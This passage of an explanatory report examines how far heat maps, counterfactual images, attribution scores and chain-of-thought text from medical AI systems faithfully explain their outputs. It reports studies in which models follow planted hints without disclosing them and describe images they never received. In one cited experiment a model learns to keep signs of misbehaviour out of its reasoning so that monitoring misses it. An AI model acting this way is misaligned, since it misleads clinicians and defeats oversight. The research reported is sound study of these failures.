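Guided backpropagation failed the randomisation test in 2018 but passed it in the study by Arun and colleagues, which used different networks and images and a different criterion for passing. In that study, a method passed if its maps for the trained and the randomised network were less alike than its maps for two randomly chosen images. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that passed in a published study will also pass on a new classifier.

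The retraining test is harder to interpret because two networks with the same accuracy may rely on different features, and their maps should then differ. Arun and colleagues accept that the maps need not match. But a radiologist may be puzzled if a routine software update moves the highlighted area on the same film.

A more serious problem with the location test is that overlap with a radiologist's outline measures whether a map is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the classifier. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest tube to drain the air, so a tube in the image predicts the label. If a classifier relies on the tube, a faithful map will highlight it. Much of the tube lies outside the outlined air, so the map will score badly even though it correctly shows what the classifier used.

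### Comparison with radiologists

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021; final version 2022) compared seven saliency methods with human experts on ten findings, including pneumothorax, fluid around the lung and an enlarged heart. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group drew their own, which showed how far experts agree.

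Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average about a quarter lower than that of the second group of radiologists. The hottest point on its map fell inside the outline 29% less often than the point a radiologist chose. It performed worst on small or irregular findings, and the gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76%. Its overlap was better than the radiologists' for consolidation, where fluid has filled an area of the lung, and atelectasis, where part of the lung has collapsed.

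A classifier can be accurate even when its heat maps are poor. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the classifier had an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point on its heat map was on the device only 36% of the time.

Low resolution may be part of the problem. Grad-CAM's grid had 14×14 cells, and the software stretched it over an image of about 2000×2000 pixels, so each cell covered roughly 20,000 pixels. On a film 35 centimetres wide, a cell is 2.5 centimetres across, which is wider than the rim of air in many small pneumothoraces. The map's smooth colours come from interpolation between cells and make it look more precise than it is.

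Saporta and colleagues also found that the maps located disease better when the classifier was more confident, although the overall correlation was weak (0.285). If that holds in practice, the maps are least reliable in uncertain cases, when radiologists are most likely to want help.

As with the heat map of the shoulder, when a map highlighted the wrong place, the study could not establish whether the map or the classifier was at fault. Saporta and colleagues worry most that someone will reject a sound classifier because of a bad map. They conclude that heat maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. If a hospital only wants to know where the disease is, Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained to find or outline it.

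### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

These experiments used convolutional networks that are now several years old, and researchers have since applied the same tests to newer designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the randomisation test to a transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and passes information between them. The transformer's maps changed considerably when the weights were random, as they should.

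*MedicalPatchNet* describes a chest X-ray classifier that scores each patch of the image and combines the scores into a diagnosis. A map of these scores therefore shows numbers that the classifier uses, whereas Grad-CAM has to reconstruct each region's contribution. The classifier's AUC was slightly lower than a conventional network's, at 0.907 against 0.908 on the ten findings that Saporta and colleagues had studied, and 0.902 against 0.911 on a larger set of 14. This is promising for anyone who wants a more faithful map, although a patch score still doesn't show what the classifier detected in the patch.

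Newer evidence is no more favourable to the older methods. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 studies of tissue slides and describes the gradients behind maps like Grad-CAM as correlational and sensitive to differences in scanners, stains and institutions. It recommends covering a highlighted region and running the model again to see whether that region influenced the prediction, which is the image version of deleting a value from a patient's record.

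Grad-CAM's developers ran a similar test on 2,510 photographs. They covered patches of each image, measured how much the score changed, and compared those changes with Grad-CAM's map. The rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 would mean that the map ranked the patches in exactly the right order. Three rival methods scored between 0.168 and 0.220, so Grad-CAM was the most faithful of the four, but all the correlations were weak.

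Covering part of a tissue slide with a blank square may change the classifier's score just because the square doesn't look like tissue. A fairer test fills the square with ordinary tissue from elsewhere, and also covers an unhighlighted region of the same size for comparison. Some methods repeat the masking with thousands of random masks per slide, which takes a lot of computing.

*Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* covers about 409 brain imaging studies published between 2017 and 2025 and reports that researchers often choose an interpretability method without considering its known weaknesses.

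### Where, but not what or why

Even a perfectly faithful heat map would show only which part of the image the network relied on. If a map for pneumothorax highlights the top of the left lung, the network may have detected the edge of the collapsed lung or a chest tube. The radiologist will tend to assume it detected whatever she can see there.

Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. Grad-CAM could locate a cat in a photograph, but its coarse map did not show clearly why the network had called it a tiger cat. They therefore multiplied the map by the output of guided backpropagation, which brought out the stripes and pointed ears. This combination, Guided Grad-CAM, failed the randomisation test in 2018, as did guided backpropagation. The added detail made the explanation more satisfying, but in that test it hardly depended on what the network had learned.

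Some evidence has no specific location in an image. Arun and colleagues mention that low lung volumes and the look of a film from a portable machine both suggest a patient in hospital, who may be more likely to have pneumonia. A classifier could detect these signs from the whole image. A heat map would still highlight some region, and if that region is the lungs, the prediction will seem to have a medical basis.

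Concept and prototype models partly show what the network found, but developers have to build them in from the start. A counterfactual image can sometimes do the same for a finished classifier.

### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is an altered version of the patient's image that the classifier labels differently. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, contrast this with highlighting, which marks regions of the original image without changing them. If the classifier labels a chest X-ray as pneumothorax, the software generates a similar X-ray that the classifier labels as normal. If the edge of the collapsed lung is gone from the new X-ray and lung markings fill the space, the classifier probably responds to the right signs. If the lung looks the same but the chest tube is gone, the classifier has probably learned to use the tube as a shortcut.

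Adjusting the pixels until the output changes is the obvious way to make a counterfactual image, but the result is usually not useful. The airliner photograph was technically a counterfactual image, since it was almost identical to the original and had a different label. It accurately reflected the network's behavior but didn't help explain it, because nobody could see what had changed.

Developers therefore use a generative model, such as a generative adversarial network (GAN) or a diffusion model, to keep the altered image realistic. In a GAN, one network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones. A diffusion model builds an image by gradually removing noise, and the classifier can steer this process towards a different diagnosis. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* says that counterfactuals must be physically possible in a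 patient, and reports that diffusion methods can avoid invisible changes like those in the airliner photograph. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful* counterfactuals for retinal images, eye specialists could hardly tell the altered images from real ones.

If the generator fails, it may draw anatomy that no patient has, and the classifier's response to an impossible chest reveals little about its response to real ones. Realistic images can also mislead. A generator that removes a pneumothorax may also lighten the film and tidy the borders, because normal films in its training data tend to look that way. When the classifier's output then changes, the doctor can't tell which alteration was responsible. To find out, someone has to make the changes one at a time and run the classifier after each.

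The retinal study suggests showing patients with diabetes how their eyes might look after good or poor blood sugar control. That use would need separate evidence, because an image that changes a classifier's output shows what the classifier responds to and isn't a forecast for the patient's eye.

### How an audit exposed a COVID-19 shortcut

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could accurately detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. As in the earlier work, the positive and negative images came from different sources. The 408 positive images were mostly figures from scientific papers and pictures from websites, while the 112,120 negative images all came from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources would therefore predict the diagnosis perfectly.

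The networks did very well on new images from the same sources, but lost half their performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. This revealed a problem but not its cause. DeGrave and colleagues ruled out some explanations by showing that the drop remained when they tested simpler models, including the regression on 1,024 features, and when they counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

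They then drew heat maps. Some highlighted the lungs, as they should. But many highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of a film, whose style differed between the two sources, or the arrows that authors had added to figures in their papers. Others highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart, which radiologists don't normally use to assess COVID-19.

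Next, DeGrave and colleagues trained GANs to turn negative images into positive ones and vice versa. The altered images had cloudier or clearer lungs, so a network could learn genuine signs of the disease from these data. But the GANs often added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably gave the altered images the opposite label.

Neither result proved that the classifiers depended on the markers, so the researchers tested this directly. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the positive image's marker and fell for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of the film also raised the predicted odds, which suggests that the classifiers were using the patient's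 position.

The heat maps suggested a few features the model might be relying on, and the swaps then confirmed that it was. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such systems on patients. Their evidence strongly supports requiring developers to do this kind of audit, but clinical trials should determine whether radiologists see the maps.

Imaging Technology News reported that at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, though it is unclear whether anyone used it for patient care. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent because doctors relied on laboratory tests.

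Testing at another hospital won't expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both sets of images. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a classifier that relies on a patient's sex will keep some of its accuracy at the second one. A heat map may not expose this shortcut either, since the signs of a patient's sex are spread across the chest. Checking the classifier's errors separately for men and women would be a better test.

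Collecting all the images from one region didn't solve the problem. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on the Valencian images, and these also did well on new images from the same collections but poorly on images from elsewhere. The negative images had come from a single hospital and the positive ones from a wider group, at different times. DeGrave and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a dataset report which hospitals the images came from and how staff processed them, so that a radiologist can predict likely shortcuts before anyone trains a network.

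## Explaining generated text and images

A classifier gives an X-ray one label, so there is only one output to explain. A model that drafts the report produces several hundred outputs in a row, and each becomes part of the input for the next.

### One token at a time

To start a draft, a language model reads the prompt, which may include the patient's record, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole draft is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

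P(draft | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the first token of the draft and yₙ is the last. A network with billions of weights calculates every factor, so nobody can read a reason from the formula as they could from MELD, and any explanation has to be post hoc.

A full attribution for a generated report would contain too many scores for a doctor to read. Suppose a model writes a 300-token report from a 2,000-token record. Each report token can depend on all 2,000 record tokens, which gives 600,000 scores, and on every earlier report token, which gives another 44,850. A doctor reading one score a second without a break would need more than a week to read them all. A full attribution for the original MELD has only three scores, one for each blood test.

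Chance also makes generated text harder to explain. Suppose that after "There is", the model gives "no" a probability of 60% and "a" a probability of 40%. If the software draws "a", the draft goes on to describe a small pneumothorax, and a later sentence may recommend a chest tube because of that description. Six out of ten drafts from the same X-ray would contain neither sentence. The draft therefore recommends a tube partly because of an earlier sentence and partly by chance.

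Software can avoid randomness by always choosing the most probable token, which makes drafts repeatable. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a stray comma in the record may change which one the software chooses, and the rest of the draft changes with it.

### Images made from noise

Diffusion models, which can also make the counterfactual X-rays described earlier, generate images by removing noise in steps. A network first learns to estimate the random noise that software has added to real images. To generate a new image, the software starts from pure noise, removes part of what the network estimates to be noise, and repeats. The chest X-ray editor in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) uses 50 steps. A text prompt or another image can steer every step, so explaining one shadow at the base of a lung means accounting for 50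 rounds of calculation on the whole image.

One medical use of diffusion models is reconstructing MRI images. A scan takes less time if the scanner makes fewer measurements, but many different images may then fit those measurements. A diffusion model can fill in the rest with whatever is most typical of its training scans, so it may draw ordinary tissue where the patient has a small tumour. Engineers can test the result by simulating the scan on the finished image and comparing the simulated measurements with the real ones. A mismatch reveals an error, but this test can't detect errors in the parts that the scanner didn't measure. Engineers can also generate several images from the same measurements. If a detail appears in only some of the images, the measurements can't have determined it.

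Developers also generate synthetic scans, for example to give a classifier more images of a rare disease or to estimate a CT image from an MRI scan. People often judge these images by how real they look. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), a radiologist with more than 35 years of experience rated 70 generated healthy mammograms and 30 real ones without knowing which were real, and often gave both kinds middling marks for realism. That is a good result for the generator, but realism is a form of plausibility, and a reconstructed scan can look perfectly real while being wrong about the patient.

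When a network generates an image from text, software can use the network's attention weights to map the regions it associated with each word. According to the paper on the X-ray editor, this association is not necessarily a faithful explanation. A more direct test is to change the word, generate the image again from the same noise and see which parts change.

### Changing one fact

The same test works for text. A user changes one fact in the record, leaves everything else alone, and generates the answer many times for each version of the record.

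Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three language models a description of two weeks of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, which can mean dangerous pressure inside the skull. Only a sentence about the patient's circumstances varied, and in some versions it gave just a US ZIP code. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent patients to the emergency room 75.1% of the time when they came from low-income ZIP codes and 63.7% of the time when they came from high-income ones. The low-income rate was higher in all six pairs of ZIP codes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini showed no reliable effect of ZIP code, although both sent more patients to the emergency room when the text stated outright that they were uninsured.

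Gemini's explanations didn't reveal this difference. None of its 2,100 responses to prompts with a ZIP code mentioned income, cost, access to care or location. They listed the same worrying symptoms for rich and poor patients. Wong points out that these symptoms need urgent evaluation in anybody, so the model was sending too few people from wealthy areas, even if uninsured patients may struggle to get an appointment with a specialist. The experiment used only one set of symptoms, and it can't show why the model treated the ZIP codes differently.

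A doctor who tried this with ten answers for each version would probably miss the effect, because chance alone would typically move the difference by about 20 percentage points, more than the 11-point gap Wong found. To detect a gap of that size reliably, she would need a few hundred answers for each version. The test therefore suits a hospital audit better than a single consultation, unless the changed fact has a very large effect.

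The details included in a patient's record can also affect what an audit finds. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that when a case included the patient's own pain rating, models copied it in 60% to 100% of responses. An audit based on such cases would find no bias because the models weren't assessing the pain. The study also compared the effect of changing the patient's race or sex with the variation between repeated runs on an unchanged case. Severity ratings changed more often with race or sex in only one model, and the difference was slight. The choice of model and its settings affected what a patient was offered more than race or sex did.

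### Swapping or removing the image

For a model that reads images, the most revealing change is to swap the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked five such models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then repeated each question with another patient's X-ray. If the question was whether the X-ray showed a pneumothorax, and only the first patient had one, a model that used the image correctly should change its answer.

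LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about equally often whether or not the new patient had the finding. The other three models used the image, but they left about half of their originally correct answers unchanged when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer.

Much of this did not show up in the accuracy scores. A language model that received no X-rays scored 55.3% on the full set of questions, ahead of LLaVA-Med and Mistral. On questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8% because it nearly always answered yes. Two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. These were open-weight models, so a commercial reporting product might do better, but a hospital can run the same swap on any product that accepts its images.

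More capable models can describe images they never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and others questions about images without supplying the images. On average, each model confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose nonexistent scans, electrocardiograms and skin photographs, it reported diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, far more often than normal results. If an upload fails, a doctor could receive a detailed description of an X-ray that the model never processed.

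Such a description isn't evidence that the model used the image. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on a set of chest X-ray questions, so it could learn only from patterns in the questions. It beat the radiologists' average by more than 10% on the test questions, and its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

Heat maps don't solve the problem either. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) covered small patches of chest X-rays to find which ones changed a model's answer, then compared those patches with the model's attention map. No model they tested both used the image and concentrated its attention on the patches that mattered. One model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time.

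Training on better explanations may improve accuracy. For *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), 501 radiologists in 71 countries talked through chest X-rays while tracing the areas they were looking at. Models trained on these recordings classified disease more accurately and tied their text more closely to the image. These models still need the swap test, because the training also makes their text more convincing when the image had no effect on it.

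### Scoring passages

Few users want 645,000 scores, but many would like to know which part of the record led to a particular sentence. Software can divide the record into, say, 20 passages and the report into 15 sentences, which leaves 300 scores. For each one, it removes a passage and measures how much less likely the sentence becomes:

score = ln P(sentence | full record) − ln P(sentence | record without the passage)

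If removing the passage lowers the sentence's probability from 8% to 1%, the passage made the sentence eight times as likely, and the score is about 2.1. This calculation requires the model's probabilities, which many vendors don't provide. When they aren't available, the user has to generate many drafts with and without the passage and count how often an equivalent sentence appears.

When software removes a fact from the patient's record to test its effect on a generated sentence, the result depends on whether the software keeps the earlier part of the draft. Suppose the record mentions a penicillin allergy, the draft's first paragraph repeats it, and the last sentence recommends a different antibiotic. If the software removes the allergy from the record but keeps the first paragraph, the recommendation may remain just as likely, because the draft still mentions the allergy. If it regenerates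 the whole draft, the allergy disappears from both the record and the draft. A score based on the regenerated draft is usually closer to what a doctor wants to know.

Repetition within the record causes a similar problem. If the allergy appears in two notes, removing only one may not change the output, so both notes get a score near zero. Removing related passages together avoids this, but someone has to identify them first.

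Afolabi and colleagues, whose hint experiment appears at the start of this report, also asked the same three commercial models to quote a phrase from the exam question for each step of their reasoning. They then blacked out one quoted phrase at a time. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer, which suggests that most of the quoted phrases weren't individually necessary. The models could still have used them, because a typical exam question contains several clues to the same diagnosis.

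Afolabi and colleagues also found that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, and took this as a sign that the stated reasons were often not the real ones. That comparison is weaker because each model initially got only 8 to 14 of the 100 questions wrong.

### Asking the model why

The easiest way for a user to get an explanation is to ask the model for one. The model generates the explanation as it does any other text, by predicting one token after another, and has no separate record of its own calculation to draw on. An explanation generated after the answer can't have contributed to that answer.

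A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so the reasoning can contribute to the answer. Researchers can test whether it does, and whether it includes what influenced the answer, by planting a hint. They ask a question with and without the hint, pick out the cases where the hint changed the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early experiments. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often then chose B on a new question where B was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Chen and colleagues put an answer directly into the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations mentioned this hint about 25% of the time,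 and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

Newer models seem less vulnerable to the first trick. When Afolabi and colleagues repeated it with medical questions, the three commercial models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. But they still followed explicit hints, as described earlier, so a model that resists one kind of influence won't necessarily resist another.

The wording of a hint also affects the results. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses six kinds of hint, including the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor and a leaked answer key, and notes that its more explicit wording may increase both how often models follow a hint and how often they mention it. A model's faithfulness percentage therefore means little unless the hint used to measure it is also reported.

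*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even in response to ordinary questions with no planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to a question and its reverse, with a different argument each time. A medical equivalent would be answering yes to both "Is drug A safer than drug B?" and "Is drug B safer than drug A?"

Barez and colleagues argue from such results that a chain of thought is not enough to explain an output. They set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought: its steps must matter to the answer, the answer must really depend on them, the text must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. The last condition is debatable, because a faithful account of bad reasoning would also contain bad reasoning, as they partly concede. The other three are reasonable, and none requires the text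 to describe every calculation in the network.

They also suggest that the text and the calculation differ because a network can work on a problem in several ways at once, while a chain of thought describes a single sequence of steps. The text may also contain a mistake that the model corrects without saying so. In one of their examples, the text gives the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next step. Anyone who continued from 16 would get a different answer from the model's.

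The problem matters in medicine because developers often present this text as the system's reasoning. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 about chain of thought. In 14 of the 35 medical papers among them, a central claim depended on the text matching the model's calculation.

### Hints in medical questions and scans

Patient records contain misleading hints similar to planted ones. A doctor writes down a wrong diagnosis, and colleagues copy it from note to note until it looks like an established fact. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, tested two forms of misleading text on 8,627 medical questions: a false clinical claim that supported a wrong option, and a bare assertion that the wrong option was correct.

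The first two numeric columns show how often each model chose the wrong option. The last two come from a subset of 1,153 questions and show how often the answer a user would see did not mention the misleading text.

| Model | Followed false claim | Followed bare assertion | Answer omitted claim | Answer omitted assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
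| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion had more influence than the false evidence, and the answers mentioned it less often. An answer that omits the misleading text isn't necessarily wrong, since the text may not have influenced the model. But GPT-5.4 had chosen the asserted option in 61% of the answers that didn't mention the assertion, compared with choosing the wrong option in only 2% of the answers that didn't mention the false evidence.

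The chain of thought was much more informative than the final answer, and mentioned the misleading text in 81% to 98% of cases. A second language model, instructed in what to look for, read an open model's chain of thought and caught 78% of the corrupted decisions, while wrongly flagging 5% of the sound ones. It never caught more than 32% from the visible answers alone. The companies behind the leading commercial models withhold the full chain of thought, so a hospital using GPT-5.4 sees only the less informative text.

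In *RadAgent*, Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues (2026) tested how hints affected reports for 1,000 chest CT scans. They added a line to the request, such as "I think the scan shows arterial wall calcification", which was sometimes true and sometimes false. When a hint changed the findings, the output of CT-Chat, which writes a report in a single step, never disclosed this. The output of RadAgent, which uses separate tools to check each region and keeps a log, disclosed it 37% of the time. When the hint was false, RadAgent kept 83.7% of its correct findings and CT-Chat kept 58.9%.

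The zero for CT-Chat is partly because radiology reports don't normally include who suggested a finding. The 37% is more informative because most of the changes due to a hint went unacknowledged even in a log designed for inspection. Radiologists can still use the log to check a particular tool's output, such as an outline of an organ, against the scan.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed a clinical detail in a question, such as the patient's age or the severity of the illness, and checked whether the chain of thought reflected the change. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same drug as its answer. Across the eleven models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of such changes were reflected in neither the chain of thought nor the answer.

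Keeping the same answer was usually fine, since two clinicians judged the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of the edited questions they reviewed. Some of the reasoning may also have left out a new age because it didn't matter. But corrupting the written steps hardly affected accuracy, and the models did just as well without writing any. These were mostly small or older models, and they could probably answer many of the exam questions in one step. On such questions, the written reasoning contributes little to the answer, so it can't explain much about how the model reached it.

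### When the written reasoning matters

Some researchers think that hint experiments understate how faithful chains of thought are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because leaving something out is different from misdescribing it. For example, a model might have used the fever and the white cell count as it described, even though the hint changed its answer.

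Another experiment by Linzmayer and Elhadad gives this some support. They took 40 chains of thought in which the small DeepSeek model had followed misleading text without mentioning it. They cut each one off at various points, attached the beginning to the same question without the misleading text, and let the model finish. Typically, about the first third of the reasoning was enough to make the wrong answer as likely as not when the misleading text was a false clinical claim, compared with almost three quarters when it was a bare assertion.

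So the written reasoning in those cases could by itself steer the model to the wrong answer. A doctor reading it could have followed how the conclusion came from the earlier steps, but she couldn't have learned from it that those steps favoured one option because of a sentence in the prompt.

Explanations can also help people predict a model's behaviour, which is the functional understanding discussed earlier. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model classifies a case, such as a patient who may have heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts how the first will classify a similar patient. The explanations improved these predictions for every model in the study, so they evidently contain real information about the models. However, an average improvement doesn't show which explanations to believe.

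Written reasoning is most credible as an explanation when the model can't do the task without it. A network does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so on a long problem it may have to write down intermediate results and use them as input. Suppose a model is working out how much liquid medicine to give an 18 kg child. At 15 mg per kilogram the dose is 270 mg, and at 120 mg per 5 ml that comes to 11.25 ml. If someone changes 270 to 360 in the written reasoning and lets the model continue, the volume should become 15 ml. If it stays at 11.25 ml, the model didn't need that line.

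Even a change to 15 ml could mean either that the model depends on its written steps or that it follows whatever text it is given. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) criticises earlier tests for not separating these explanations. It edits clinical details in models' reasoning about medical images and controls for where the edits seem to come from. Barez and colleagues add that some models solve more problems when they can write meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, before answering. Longer text can therefore help by allowing more calculation, whatever its content.

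Barez and colleagues accept that chains of thought may be more faithful on hard tasks, and recommend measuring faithfulness task by task. In a hospital, a chain of thought therefore deserves more attention when a model calculates a dose in several steps than when it names a drug it could have named immediately.

Models need written reasoning for fewer tasks than they used to. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its chain of thought, and that the model can do many more tasks without one. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models, though it said its written reasoning remained legible and informative. Results from 2025 models may therefore make the newest ones look more transparent than they are.

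Training can also make the text a less faithful account of how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless, and it learned to keep signs of misbehavior out of its reasoning while still misbehaving. A medical developer who rewards reasoning that doctors like could unintentionally cause the same problem. Researchers can look for what the text leaves out by studying the network's internal activity, but hospitals rarely have the access this requires.

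### Checking the output instead

Often a doctor only needs to know whether a generated sentence is true, not why the model wrote it. If a draft recommends a repeat CT scan in twelve months for a small lung nodule and cites a guideline, she can check that the guideline exists, that it gives twelve months for nodules of that size, and that it applies to this patient, which it may not if the patient has had cancer. If all of that holds, the recommendation has good support, even if the model didn't use the guideline to produce it.

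Some tools search a library and add relevant passages to the prompt before the model writes. To test whether a cited passage influenced the draft, a developer can change "twelve months" to "six months" in the passage and generate the draft again. If the new draft still recommends twelve months, the figure probably came from the model's training or another part of the prompt, and the model added the citation as support. A developer could also use this test to show the FDA where a recommendation came from. When a tool does no search, the model may cite a paper that doesn't exist, so the first step is to check that the paper exists.

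Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that the field should stop trying to win users' trust with post hoc explanations. They propose that experts verify AI predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without making claims about what happens inside the system. This is mostly good advice for an AI-drafted radiology report, because the radiologist can check the draft against the film, the earlier scans and the patient's record. For example, she can check "no change since March" by opening the scan from March.

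A model's own explanation can help with that even when it is unfaithful. Barez and colleagues describe the view that a model might reach the right diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, then justify it with textbook medicine. This justification misdescribes how the model reached its answer, but it gives the doctor specific claims to check against the patient. They warn that it may also lead the doctor to trust the model too much and hide an error that affects many patients. LLaVA-Med's constant yes shows how this can happen. The answer passes the check whenever a patient has a pneumothorax, but patients without one get the same answer.

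Some outputs can't be verified when the doctor needs them. Nobody can check a predicted 30% risk of death against a single patient, and a reconstructed scan may be the only picture of the tissue it shows. For these outputs, a hospital has to rely on validation across many patients and on tests like the ones above.

Checking every sentence of a draft also won't reveal what the draft leaves out. If the model missed a rib fracture, the draft has no sentence or citation about it to check, so the radiologist has to examine the film herself.

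## Reverse-engineering a generative model

Swapping an X-ray or changing one fact in a record shows what affects a draft, but not what happens inside the model. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work this out from the network's internal activity, the numbers its layers pass along as it processes each token. For some short answers, researchers can now trace part of the path from a prompt to a word and test the result by interfering with that path. They are a long way from doing this for a whole radiology report.

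Studying neurons one at a time reveals little about a model, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Khosravi's *Beyond Explainability* gives the example of a neuron in a chest X-ray model that might respond to both a pneumothorax and fluid around the lung. The usual explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons and reuse those neurons for other concepts.

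### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate this mixture into features, which in this field are patterns of internal activity and not the model's inputs. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, applied one to MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts chest X-ray reports. They did the following:

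1. They ran MAIRA-2 on about 158,000 studies and recorded its activity at the middle layer, which is a list of 4,096 numbers for each token.
2. They trained the autoencoder to rewrite each list as a combination of features from a dictionary of 16,384, with about 256 active at a time, and to rebuild the original numbers from that combination.
3. They gave GPT-4o examples of text where a feature was active and where it wasn't, and had it write a label for the feature.
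4. They raised or lowered one feature while MAIRA-2 wrote a report, and compared the result with the original report.

The rebuilt activity is a weighted sum, as in a regression:

x̂ = b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₘdₘ

Here each d is a feature's fixed pattern of numbers, each h measures how active that feature is, and b is a constant. In the basic version, training minimises the squared difference between x̂ and the recorded activity x, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the h's. The penalty pushes most of the h's to zero, which makes the combination sparse. Without it, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once, and the result would be as hard to read as the recorded activity.

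The table shows a made-up example with three numbers and two active features.

| | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chest tube", pattern [1, 0, 1], activity 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| "Left side", pattern [1, 1, 0], activity 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rebuilt activity | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Recorded activity | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Left over | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both features contribute to the first number, 3, so nobody could interpret it on its own. The dictionary's features don't account for the 0.5 left over in the third number. To remove "chest tube", a researcher subtracts its contribution from the recorded activity, which leaves [1, 1, 0.5], and runs the rest of the model from there.

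### Features in radiology models

Most of MAIRA-2's features were hard to label. Bouzid and colleagues scored each label by how well a language model could use it to predict whether the feature would be active on new examples. Only 288 features (1.8%) had labels that scored above 0.75, while 46% had labels that scored below 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The best labels were specific, such as the placement or removal of chest tubes (0.96) and the word "however" when it introduces a possible problem (0.93).

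Even a well-labelled feature often had effects that its label didn't suggest. For example, raising the feature for "immediate notification of findings by telephone" added a pneumothorax to one report. Across the features tested, changes unrelated to the label outnumbered related ones, and even for the best feature, only 11.3% of reports changed in the intended way and no other. Some side effects may reflect real medical associations, such as collapsed lung tissue appearing alongside fluid, but most do not.

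*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) made the features part of the reporting system. The system, SAE-Rad, finds the active features in the output of an X-ray image network, looks up their labels and has a language model turn the labels into a report. It scored 37.2 out of 100 on factual accuracy, compared with 50.4 for MAIRA-2 and 30.0 for copying the report of the most similar training image. In a small study, one radiologist reviewed 165 sentences from SAE-Rad, a rival model and the copying method, and found about half as many significant errors in SAE-Rad's.

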